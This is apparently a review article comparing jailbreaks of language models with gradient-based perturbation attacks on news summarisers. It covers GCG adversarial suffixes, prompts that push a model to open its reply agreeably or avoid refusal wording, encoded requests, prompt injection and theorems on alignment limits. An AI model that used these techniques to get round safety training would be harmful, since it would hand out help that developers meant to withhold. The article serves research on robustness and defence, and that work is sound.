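# Jailbreaks and gradient-based perturbations of language models

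## What a perturbation and a jailbreak are

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. A gradient-based perturbation is a small change to an input, such as replacing a word in a news article, chosen using the model's gradients to worsen or redirect the output. Both belong to the study of adversarial examples, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as modified inputs that make a deployed machine-learning model misclassify or misbehave.

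Adversarial examples are older than language models. In 2004 researchers showed that simple spam filters had them, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general way to make them for neural networks by following the gradient. An altered photograph could look unchanged to a person while the classifier gave it the label the attacker had chosen. Work on text came to include attacks on two quite different behaviours: doing an ordinary task well, such as summarising, and refusing a harmful request. Whether a model's robustness in summarising predicts its robustness in refusing depends partly on how much the two kinds of attack have in common.

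### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Each token has an embedding, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers learned in training. Tokens are discrete, so no token lies halfway between "bank" and "tank", but an embedding vector can change by any small amount.

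The model's output is a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of a whole text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability for some target text. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, write it out token by token. For an input x and a target of M tokens, y₁ to y_M:

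loss(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_M | x, y₁, …, y_M−1)

Suppose the target has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The product is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. If a changed input lifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.33.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into the calculation. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number grew slightly. During training, developers compute slopes for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and computes slopes for the input. The attacker then looks for a change to the input that raises the loss on a good summary, in order to spoil it, or lowers the loss on a particular output, in order to obtain it.

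Using the gradient is fairly simple with images, because pixel values are continuous. NIST describes one method that shifts the whole image in a single step along the gradient, and another that takes many steps, moving the image back within the permitted distance of the original after each one. Text is harder because replacing one token with another is a discrete jump, and the gradient at the original token may poorly predict the effect of the replacement. Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacements, run the model on them and keep whichever works best. They can also bypass tokens, but only if they can feed vectors straight into the model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, where they optimised a "soft prompt" of 80 free embeddings that need not match any words.

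### How an aligned model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) describes as prone to unrestricted or unsafe output.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the later stages of training, following OpenAI's work on GPT-3. The model first trains on example replies that paid workers wrote to users' prompts. People then score or rank alternative outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The preferences cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and harmlessness includes refusing instructions that could hurt someone. A model trained this way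 is called aligned, and when it declines a request, the response is called a refusal.

Training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests, but the model may still have the knowledge it absorbed as a base model. Kadali and Papalexakis work with "abliterated" models, which are instruction-trained models whose safety components have been removed or disabled. These behave more like base models. Some developers add a safety classifier, a separate system that checks inputs, outputs or internal states and blocks harmful use. An attacker must then get past both the model's tendency to refuse and the classifier.

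Why the tendency gives way under some inputs is still poorly understood. Peláez-González and colleagues propose three weaknesses, two of which they take from earlier work:

- Competing objectives: the request falls where helpfulness and harmlessness pull apart, and helpfulness wins.
- Mismatched generalisation: pretraining covered a kind of input that safety training never reached.
- Lack of robustness: safety training did reach the area but with too few examples, so that small disturbances of the input can undo the refusal.

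Only the lack of robustness closely resembles what a perturbation study measures. If most jailbreaks relied on it, how stable a model is under small changes to a news article might be a fair hint of how reliable its refusals are. The other two weaknesses have little to do with sensitivity to small changes, and a model could in principle have both even if such changes barely affected it.

### The two attacks side by side

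A perturbation has a perturbation budget, a limit on how far the changed input may differ from the original (for example, one word or 5% of the tokens). A bad result counts as an error because the budget keeps the input close to the original. If an attacker could rewrite a whole article, a different summary would be correct, but if the attacker only swaps one word for a near-synonym, the summary should stay much the same. Jailbreaks need no such limit, because the model should refuse a harmful request however much text the attacker adds around it.

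The attacks also differ in the access they require. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of an online service. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for intermediate cases, such as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

| | Gradient-based perturbation | Jailbreak |
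|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Worsen or redirect the output of a task such as summarising | Get help that the model's developers trained it to refuse |
| What the attacker may change | A few characters, words or tokens, within the budget | Anything in the prompt, including its framing, added text and earlier turns of the conversation |
| Access needed | White-box, to the target or to a stand-in model | Black-box is enough for many; white-box for those found with gradients |
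| Does the text stay readable? | Mostly, since little of it changes, though single words may look odd | Yes for most prompts that people or models write; optimised suffixes often look like gibberish |
| How researchers measure success | The fall in a quality score such as ROUGE | Attack success rate, according to a judge |

The columns overlap, as the split entries for jailbreaks suggest. Najmuldeen and Mousavi divide jailbreaks into token-level attacks, which search over individual tokens, and prompt-level attacks, which rely on the prompt's meaning and tend to read naturally. The best-known token-level method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to optimise a suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The suffix is a jailbreak, but the attacker finds it with much the same methods used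 to perturb a news article.

Kadali and Papalexakis contrast the often imperceptible perturbations of vision and speech with attacks on language models, which they say mainly exploit meaning, syntax and context. This description fits prompt-level jailbreaks well but optimised suffixes poorly, since such a suffix is plainly visible and looks like nonsense to a human reader.

It is more accurate, then, to describe an attack by both how the attacker found the input and which behaviour the input breaks. An attacker can use gradients to spoil a summary or to break a refusal. A person can also do either by hand, by rewording an article until the summary goes wrong or by inventing a pretext for a harmful request. A study that compares a gradient attack on a summariser with a role-play jailbreak of a chatbot changes both the method and the behaviour, so any difference in the results could come from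 either. Using gradients against both behaviours in the same model is a cleaner comparison.

### Prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants forbidden help. In what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a web page might carry out a command that a stranger has written on it.

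In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the British cyber-security agency NCSC traces prompt injection to developers who join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt and then rely on a boundary between the two that current language models do not enforce. The security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

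People use these terms loosely. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST's terms also overlap somewhat, since NIST defines direct prompt injection as a user's instructions overriding those of the application's developer, which a jailbreak can also do. In summarisation, an injected document contains an instruction for the model to follow, while a perturbed document makes the summary go wrong without one.

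### Measuring success

Researchers who attack summarisation models usually measure summary quality with ROUGE, a family of scores for word overlap with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Suppose the reference is "the council approved the new bridge" and a model writes "the council rejected the new bridge". The model's summary contains five of the six reference words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.83, and three of the five word pairs, for a ROUGE-2 recall of 0.6, but it states the opposite of what happened. "Councillors gave a second crossing the go-ahead" is roughly right but contains only one of the six reference words. A fall in ROUGE after a perturbation therefore shows that the wording moved away from the reference,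 but not necessarily that the summary got worse.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which a judge decides the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model. Najmuldeen and Mousavi, for example, ran GCG on 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks and counted an attack as successful when an automated judge scored the reply above 0.5. The rate for one version of Llama 3 was 28%, or 14 requests in 50.

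Such figures are hard to compare across studies, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The judge only approximates what the researchers mean by harm, and the set of requests differs from study to study. The success rate also depends heavily on how successes are counted. If a method works on a tenth of independent attempts, its success rate is 10% when each request gets one attempt, and about 99.5% when each gets fifty and a single success is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

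ROUGE and attack success rate also have no common unit. ROUGE measures how closely an output's wording matches a reference text, while attack success rate is the share of attacks judged successful, so a ten-point fall in ROUGE can't be compared in size with a ten-point rise in attack success. Robustness across the two behaviours has to be compared another way, such as by checking whether the models that rank high for robustness on one also rank high on the other.

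### Two meanings of "transfer"

In this literature, "transfer" normally means attack transfer, where an attack found on one model works on another. Transfer makes white-box methods relevant to closed systems, because an attacker can optimise a suffix on a model with public weights and then send it to a commercial one. Gupta and colleagues cite GCG as a prominent case, in which suffixes from open models worked on proprietary chatbots. But transfer is uneven. When they optimised suffixes on pairs of models that handle both text and images and tried them on 14 others, a single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

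Their soft prompts, by contrast, mostly failed on other models. Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with two imaginary networks that compute the same function but store their internal representations in different coordinates. A change to the input text damages both equally, but a vector added to one network's internal representation points in a different direction in the other network. If the coordinates differ by a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a model of seven or eight billion parameters, their formula gives a typical effect on the second network of about 1% of the effect on the first, and that effect is as likely to help as to harm.

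The other meaning concerns behaviours, and "carry over" is a clearer name for it. A robustness result carries over if what holds for one behaviour of a model, such as summarising, also holds for another behaviour of the same model, such as refusing. Attack transfer is about the same behaviour in different models, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a suffix that breaks refusal in ten models suggests that their refusals share a weakness, but it doesn't show how any of them would summarise an article with one word changed.

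## Theoretical accounts of how the two attacks differ

### The two optimisation problems

An attack on a summariser starts from an article x and a good summary of it, y. The attacker's problem, as Chen, Long and colleagues (2023) write it in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, is to find a changed article x′ that solves:

maximise −log P(y | x′), subject to R(x′, x) ≤ ε

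The attacker maximises the loss on the good summary. R measures how far x′ is from x, for instance by counting changed words, and ε is the perturbation budget.

The formula assumes that y is still the right summary after the change, which is sometimes doubtful. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an article describes Barack Obama asking voters to support his government's economic policies, and the attack replaces "government" with "party". The summariser then attributed the policies to the Republicans, which is wrong under either wording. But if it had correctly written "his party's policies", its summary would also have moved away from y, and the formula would have counted the attack as partly successful.

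A jailbreak search does not require the new prompt to resemble the original. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) starts from a harmful prompt x that the model refuses and defines the attack as finding a prompt x′ whose response falls in a set of unsafe responses. Read literally, this definition would count an unsafe reply on an unrelated topic as a success. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) also requires the response to be on topic for the original request, and labels a reply "unclear" if, for example, the model misunderstood a disguised request. Under this stricter definition, the attacker looks for any x′ whose response serves the harmful request in x.

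### What the differences mean for defence

A closeness limit gives the defender a finite problem. Suppose a sentence has 30 words and the attacker may replace one of them with any of 50 near-synonyms. The defender can run the model on all 1,500 possible inputs. This becomes impractical when the attacker may replace more words, but the limit still helps. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that earlier principled defences relied on such bounds. Certified defences prove that no input within the bound changes the output, and adversarial training trains the model on the worst inputs that a search finds within it.

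An attacker who adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ options, and can add more tokens. Defenders can train against known jailbreaks or look for signs of an attack, but each measure covers only some of the possible attacks. For example, perplexity filters reject text that a language model rates as very improbable. According to the review in *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024), these filters work against GCG's suffixes but not against jailbreaks that people write.

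Since harmful output is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, a chatbot's defender can also check the output alone. This doesn't work for a summary, because a false one may look plausible to someone who hasn't seen the article. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that this difference makes jailbreaks easier to stop than older adversarial examples. They reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts.

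Refusal should be stable under most small edits to a prompt, but it must also be sensitive to some of them. To locate the neurons involved in refusing, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko use pairs of prompts that are similar in content and structure, one malicious and one benign. A model that ignored every small change would get one prompt in each pair wrong. Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a news story that a model is asked to summarise. Perturbation studies try to exclude such changes, so stability under the edits they test is close to what one wants from a summariser. Chen and colleagues, for example, exclude antonyms and leave the names of people and places unchanged.

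### Choosing a word with the gradient

A toy example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how a budget affects the attacker's choice. The current word has the embedding (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss there is (−0.5, 2). To estimate how much a replacement would raise the loss, the attacker multiplies the change in each coordinate by the matching component of the gradient and adds the results. This is called a first-order estimate because it ignores the curvature of the loss.

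| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1.2, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Change from the current word | (0.2, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| Estimated rise in loss | −0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.1 | −0.5 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.6 = 1.3 |
| Distance from the current word | 0.22 | 0.63 |

A budget of 0.3 excludes B, so the attacker must use A, which has a thirteenth of the estimated damage. Without a budget, the attacker would choose B. However, B's estimate is less reliable because the error from ignoring curvature grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the loss curves similarly in both directions, this error is about eight times as large for B as for A.

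The budget in this example limits distance in embedding space, but many studies limit the number of words changed instead. Chen and colleagues' attack, SummAttacker, picks the candidate whose direction of change makes the smallest angle with the gradient. The cosine of that angle is 0.22 for A and almost 1 for B, so SummAttacker would choose B, and a one-word budget would allow it. The meaning stays close to the original because a language model supplies the shortlist of plausible replacements. Two studies with a one-word budget may therefore permit quite different changes.

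In a gradient-based jailbreak the sign is reversed, so the best candidate is the one with the most negative estimate, at whatever distance.

### Why safety training fails

The difference described so far is in what the attacker may change. Wei and colleagues looked instead at why the model fails, and proposed two of the weaknesses already described, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

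An attacker can exploit competing objectives by writing a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way. For example, the prompt might tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, because refusals rarely follow such openings in the kind of text the model learned from.

Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. A prompt that told the model to begin its reply agreeably succeeded on 7, while the same prompt with a neutral greeting instead succeeded on 2. A prompt that forbade the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on 8, but on none when they inverted its rules. The samples are small, but the controls suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the extra text.

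The conflict also appears in the mathematics of training. In the usual last stage, as Su and colleagues set it out, the developer maximises:

average reward − λ × (divergence from the earlier model)

The reward reflects human preferences, and the divergence term stops the model from drifting into useless behaviour, such as giving every user the same answer. But the term also preserves some probability for any harmful reply that the earlier model could produce. Su and colleagues changed the term for harmful prompts only, so that training pulled the model towards the earlier model's answer to the same prompt with a safety preface. Across 11 kinds of test prompt on a standard benchmark, the average attack success rate fell from 42% to 37%. It fell from 53% to 47.5% for GCG suffixes and from 37% to 31% for human-written jailbreaks. The conflict in the objective therefore seems to contribute to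 the success of both kinds of attack, though most of the attacks that had worked before the change still worked after it.

To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues wrote the 32 requests in a standard text encoding, which a model may learn to read in pretraining without learning to refuse requests written in it. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only one harmful answer, and 29 of its replies were "unclear", apparently because it could not decode the requests well enough to follow them.

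Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Training against particular attacks was not enough either. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt they tried, but at least one of their 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) reported in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that combined techniques worked better than single ones against an open OpenAI model. This fits the same explanation, although they used only 70 prompts.

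All this evidence is indirect. Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models, so they inferred the causes by looking at which prompts worked.

### Do these explanations apply to a summariser?

The competing-objectives account explains little about a model that is fine-tuned only on pairs of articles and summaries and never refuses anything, because there is no safety objective for an attacker to set against the others. The account fits a summariser trained on human preferences somewhat better. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies one analysis to both safety training and summarisation from human feedback, which suggests how similar the training can be. But when another objective overrides human preferences in a summariser, the result is a summary that people like less rather than forbidden content.

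Mismatched generalisation fits poorly too. When Chen and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their attack had made a summary worse, the replacement words were on average four times rarer than the originals. They infer that the model did not understand rare words well, which would mean the attack exploited a lack of ability. An encoded jailbreak instead depends on the model's ability, because a model that can't read the request can't fulfil it.

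If this is right, greater capability could make models more robust to perturbations but less robust to jailbreaks. A model that has read more text is more likely to know an unusual synonym, and also more likely to understand a disguised request. This is a conjecture, and better safety training could offset the effect. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that summarises perturbed articles well will also refuse reliably. Summarisers can show a weak form of mismatch, as when a model fine-tuned on news handles legal prose badly despite having seen plenty of it in pretraining. But a summariser has no safeguard that can fail while its ability to do the task remains.

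Lack of robustness describes both behaviours more naturally, and Peláez-González and colleagues classify optimised suffixes under it. However, only five of the 18 text attacks in that category use gradients to search, and several others have a language model rewrite the whole request. The category therefore covers more than sensitivity to small changes, and a summariser's score under one-word swaps would correspond to only part of it.

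### A theorem on the limits of alignment

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, try to prove that some jailbreak must always exist. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem then needs these assumptions:

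- α is greater than zero, however small.
- The average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence has a log probability under P₋ that is, on average, more than β higher than under P₊, however long the text already is.

Under these assumptions, for any small margin m, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + m. Its length in sentences is:

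(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/m + log 4)

The prompt consists of text that P₋, the bad component, would be likely to write. Each sentence makes P₋ a better explanation of the text so far and multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β. If β is 5 and α is two in a billion, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate for Llama models, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. The odds are even after four sentences and about 148 to 1 in favour of P₋ after five. With a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 4.7 sentences.

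Defenders gain little by making the bad component rarer, because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically with rarity. Training that made the component a thousand times rarer would add only about 1.4 sentences to the prompt. Generating 1,000 responses and keeping the best-behaved one would add about another 1.4. Wolf and colleagues also found hints that training on human feedback raises β, perhaps fivefold. If so, they conjecture, the training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

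How well the theorem applies to real models depends on its assumptions. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so the mixture alone is not a restrictive assumption. The theorem also assumes that the worse part stays bad after every possible prompt and always remains easy to distinguish from the better one, which is a much stronger claim. Nobody can extract such a component from a real model, so in their tests on Llama 2, Wolf and colleagues used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. About three sentences of its text made the chat model behave badly too. That is close to what the theory predicts, but the tests covered disagreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are different from complying with a harmful request.

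There are other objections:

- The score applies to the next sentence only, whereas harmful help usually takes many. Su and colleagues criticise earlier theory for treating models as generators of single sentences, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work.
- Real behaviour has no agreed true score, since people disagree about what counts as harmful.
- The theorem covers a model with fixed weights and no separate safety classifier. It also assumes that the prompt can be long enough, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that a length limit could in theory serve as a guardrail.

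Su and colleagues offer a rival theorem with a different bound. They split each prompt into a concept, which carries the harmful content, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query freely but can shift the model's distribution over outputs by only a limited amount. A jailbreak then becomes very likely if the concept has many more harmful answers than safe ones. Treating whole answers is an improvement, but the theorem assumes that rewording can push the outputs some distance towards harm, and that distance is much of what a theory should explain.

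Neither theorem predicts how a summariser responds to a small change in the article. One could apply Wolf and colleagues' result by letting P₋ stand for misleading summaries, but the attack would then add several misleading sentences. Five such sentences would fit a 5% budget only if the article had about a hundred.

### Jailbreaks as adversarial examples with looser rules

Some researchers see less difference between the two attacks and treat a jailbreak as an adversarial example under a looser threat model, one that assumes fewer limits on what the attacker can do. Su and colleagues explicitly build on the analogy with attacks on image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier guide to testing defences, held that the harm and the way the attacker causes it depend on the domain and the adversary. A requirement that the altered input stay close to the original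 would then be one possible rule among many.

The two attacks are mathematically similar to some extent. In both, the attacker maximises an objective over a set of permitted inputs, and enlarging the set and changing the objective turns a perturbation attack into a jailbreak search. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes jailbreak methods as changing the surface of the prompt while preserving its harmful meaning, much as a synonym swap is supposed to preserve the meaning of an article. In each case the model responds to the wording when it should respond to the meaning.

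Wei and colleagues disagree on one point, arguing that jailbreaks elicit capabilities the model has, whereas adversarial examples cause it to make errors. The disagreement is partly about words, since a failure to refuse can be called an error. But the distinction matters for prediction, because restraining an ability is a different task from fixing a gap in ability.

Even if the looser-rules view is correct, it implies only that a model that withstood every possible input for a single behaviour would also withstand every small change to an input. Withstanding every small change does not imply withstanding every input, since a model might refuse a harmful request under all one-word edits and still comply when the request comes inside a story. Robustness in one behaviour, such as summarising, does not logically imply either kind of robustness in another, such as refusing, so any link would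 have to be found by experiment.

Rando and colleagues accept that jailbreaks belong to adversarial machine learning, and argue that this is bad news. After a decade of work, researchers still haven't solved the simple problem of small changes to images, for example changes of at most 8 out of 255 levels per pixel. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks, which are less precisely defined, are a worse problem in three ways.

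A jailbreak is harder to define than a gradient-based perturbation because "harmful" has no formal meaning and researchers don't agree on which attacks should count. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful text that the user has supplied technically produces harmful output but reveals no interesting weakness.

Language models are harder to defend than image classifiers. Gradient methods reliably found stronger attacks on image classifiers than people could, but at the time of writing the best attacks on language models often came from human experts. Defenders of language models therefore had no automatic way to find the worst case and train on it. Without a bound on what an attacker could do, they also had little hope of proving that a defence works.

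Jailbreaking is also harder to evaluate. Some automated judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply is harmless. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through every harmful reply the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

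Rando and colleagues consider several replies, including that the field has moved from a toy problem to a messy real one, and that newer models are harder to attack. They grant that the second may be true of average attacks, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. The looser problem is more realistic, and a company deciding whether to release a model can't ignore an attack because it exceeds some word limit. For scientific purposes, however, their advice to study narrower problems seems sound. Examples include jailbreaks restricted to a fixed-length prefix or to bounded changes within a sentence, restrictions that researchers have mostly avoided. A study could then apply the same limits to attacks on a harmful request and on a news article, and compare refusal with summarisation without also changing what the attacker is allowed to do.

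## Gradient attacks on summarisation models in controlled experiments

Since 2018, researchers have edited news articles under tight word limits, using the summariser's gradients to choose the edits, and measured how the summary changed. The model and the rest of the article stay fixed, so researchers can attribute a change in the summary to the edit. This makes the design good for measuring how sensitive a summary's content is to particular words. The early models had no refusal behaviour to test. They were also far weaker than current chatbots, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

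### Seq2Sick

In *Seq2Sick* (2018; conference version 2020), Cheng, Yi and colleagues attacked sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another. Their summariser was a recurrent network, a design that transformers have since largely replaced. They trained it on 380,000 pairs from Gigaword, a newswire collection, and attacked it on 1,000 inputs from Gigaword and on inputs from two smaller collections, 624 from DUC2003 and 500 from DUC2004. The inputs averaged 30 to 36 words.

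The attack has two versions. In the non-overlapping version, the new summary must have a different word from the original summary at every position. Before choosing a word, the model gives each word in its vocabulary a score. The loss at position t is:

max(−m, score of the original word at t − highest score of any other word at t)

The attacker minimises the sum of these losses. If the original word scores 7 and the highest-scoring other word scores 5, the position contributes 2. Once another word leads by the margin m, the contribution stays at −m, and the attacker can reduce the sum only by lowering the losses at other positions.

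In the keyword version, the attacker tries to force chosen words into the summary, at any position. For a single keyword k, the loss is the smallest value, over all positions t, of:

max(−m, highest score of any other word at t − score of k at t)

Taking the smallest value directs the search to the position where k is closest to being the model's top-scoring word. The same position might be the closest for two keywords, so Cheng and colleagues exclude any position that a keyword already occupies. This version is closer to a jailbreak search because the attacker pushes the model towards particular words.

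Following the gradient of either loss leads to vectors that match no real word. Cheng and colleagues therefore project the vectors back to real words after every step and compute the next gradient from there. When they instead waited until the end of the search to replace each vector with the nearest real embedding, the keyword attack failed on all 100 Gigaword inputs they tested. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the nearest word can be far from the point that the search reached.

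They also add two penalties, so that the attacker minimises:

loss + λ₁ × (sum of the distances that the words move) + λ₂ × (sum of the distances to the nearest real embeddings)

The first penalty, group lasso, keeps the number of changed words small. If an attack needs three units of movement in total, a penalty on squared distance is 9 for moving one word three units but only 3 for moving three words one unit each, so it encourages small movements in nearly every word. The group lasso penalty is 3 in both cases. The method also shrinks every movement by a fixed amount and cancels any movement smaller than that amount. If the amount is 0.5, a movement of 0.4 disappears and a movement of 2 becomes 1.5, so most words stay unchanged.

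The second penalty keeps the search close to the embeddings of real words. Some regions of the embedding space contain few or no words, so the nearest word to a point there may be far away.

The table gives the success rates, with the average number of changed words in brackets.

| Attack | Gigaword | DUC2003 | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping | 86.0% (2.17) | 85.2% (2.90) | 84.2% (2.50) |
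| One keyword | 99.8% (2.04) | 99.6% (2.25) | 99.6% (2.21) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% (4.96) | 87.6% (5.57) | 87.8% (5.1) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.86) | 38.3% (9.35) | 37.4% (9.3) |

Forcing in three keywords meant changing more than a quarter of the input, and the attack still failed more often than it succeeded.

An attack could count as successful even when the new summary was reasonably accurate. One input reported that Slobodan Milosevic had ordered army units back to barracks and might well avoid an attack by NATO. Changing one word changed the summary from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo", which the input roughly supports. The non-overlapping criterion also compares words position by position, so adding one word to the front of an otherwise identical summary would usually count as a complete success.

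The edited inputs did not always keep their meaning either. Cheng and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on 500 of them and found that the predicted sentiment changed for only 2.2%, but a sentence's meaning can change even when its sentiment does not. In one keyword attack, the edits introduced the words "detectives" and "apprehended" into a sentence about North Korea's fourth winter of food shortages, and the model's summary described a police arrest. A person summarising the garbled sentence might also have mentioned the police.

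Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are more robust than image classifiers. A reader can notice a single changed word, whereas an attacker can change every pixel of an image imperceptibly. A summariser also has an almost unlimited number of possible outputs, compared with perhaps ten or a thousand for an image classifier, so forcing one particular output is much harder. This explains reasonably well why an attacker can't easily dictate a whole summary. But having so many possible outputs also gives the model more ways to go wrong, and Cheng and colleagues left out the easier goal of changing the summary in any way because their method could already achieve it every time. Their conclusion is therefore about how visible the edits are and how much control the attacker gets, and is little evidence of how stable the summary is.

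### SummAttacker

Chen and colleagues tried harder to preserve the article's meaning with their 2023 attack, SummAttacker. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each input token contributes as the model writes each word. The attack selects the word containing the token with the highest weight at any point in the summary. A language model then proposes ten replacements that fit the context, and the gradient ranks them. SummAttacker therefore chooses only from plausible words, whereas Seq2Sick considers all the words at once and may end up with an absurd one.

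One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a court report describing how Zacarias Moussaoui repeatedly rejected his court-appointed defence attorney. The pretrained model BART originally ended its summary with "defense attorneys". When the attack replaced "attorney" with "barrister", the summary ended with "defense barris", cutting the new word short. The researchers point out that British and American writers could therefore get summaries of different quality for the same story. The truncated word left the facts intact, but in another example, replacing "wildfire" with "bonfire" led a model to place an Idaho fire near a Californian ski resort.

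Attacks could edit up to one word per text in Gigaword and up to 5% of tokens in CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles that average about 700 words. On Gigaword, the ROUGE-1 score (0 to 100) of SSTIA, a summariser trained with extra variation in its target summaries, fell by 4.01 points, about a tenth of its score on unedited text. On CNN/DailyMail, the average ROUGE score of a model trained with R3F fell by 7.33 points, even though R3F adds random noise during training to make models more robust.

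Chen and colleagues say that short articles are more vulnerable because each word matters more. The drop was larger on the long articles, but the budget for them was also larger, at roughly 35 changed words instead of one. A direct test would use the same budget for both lengths.

To check the edits, three doctoral students rated 100 original and 100 edited texts from 1 to 5 for meaning and grammar. On Gigaword, the average rating for meaning fell from 4.4 for the originals to 4.1 for the edited texts, and the average for grammar fell from 4.7 to 4.5. On CNN/DailyMail, meaning fell from 4.4 to 4.0 and grammar from 4.6 to 4.2. The edits were therefore mostly acceptable, though slightly noticeable.

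The students rated the articles, not the summaries, so the evidence of harm comes mostly from automatic scores, which can exaggerate it. Changing "spokesman" to "spokesperson" in a story about the Philippine president, Fidel Ramos, changed SSTIA's summary from "philippine president may need heart surgery" to "ramos may need heart surgery". Both summaries are correct, but the reference summary contains "philippine president", so ROUGE-1 recall falls from six words in seven to four in seven.

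### Training against perturbations

Chen and colleagues' defence, DASum, trains the summariser on both the original articles and versions edited by SummAttacker, with the same target summaries. During training, the decoder, the part of the model that writes the summary, normally receives the correct previous word. DASum also gives it a second input, the average of the embeddings of all the words to which the model gave high probability, and blends the hidden states from the two inputs at a random layer. A further loss term penalises differences between the model's predictions for the original and altered versions.

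On attacked Gigaword articles, DASum scored 38.15 on ROUGE-1, compared with 36.55 for SSTIA and 35.23 for BART. On attacked CNN/DailyMail articles, it scored 42.17, compared with 37.49 for the next-best model. The edited articles contributed most. Without them, the Gigaword score fell by 1.44 points, compared with 0.79 without the blended states. However, DASum was trained on the output of the same attack used to test it, so these gains are better evidence of resistance to a familiar kind of edit than of resistance to edits in general.

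Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, used gradients to reduce bias. Summarisers sometimes guess a person's nationality from their name, even when the article gives a different one. AdvSumm leaves the text alone and changes the vectors that the encoder, the part of the model that reads the article, passes to the decoder:

new vector = old vector + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Each number moves by ε in the direction that makes the correct summary less likely. The model is then trained to produce the correct summary despite these changes.

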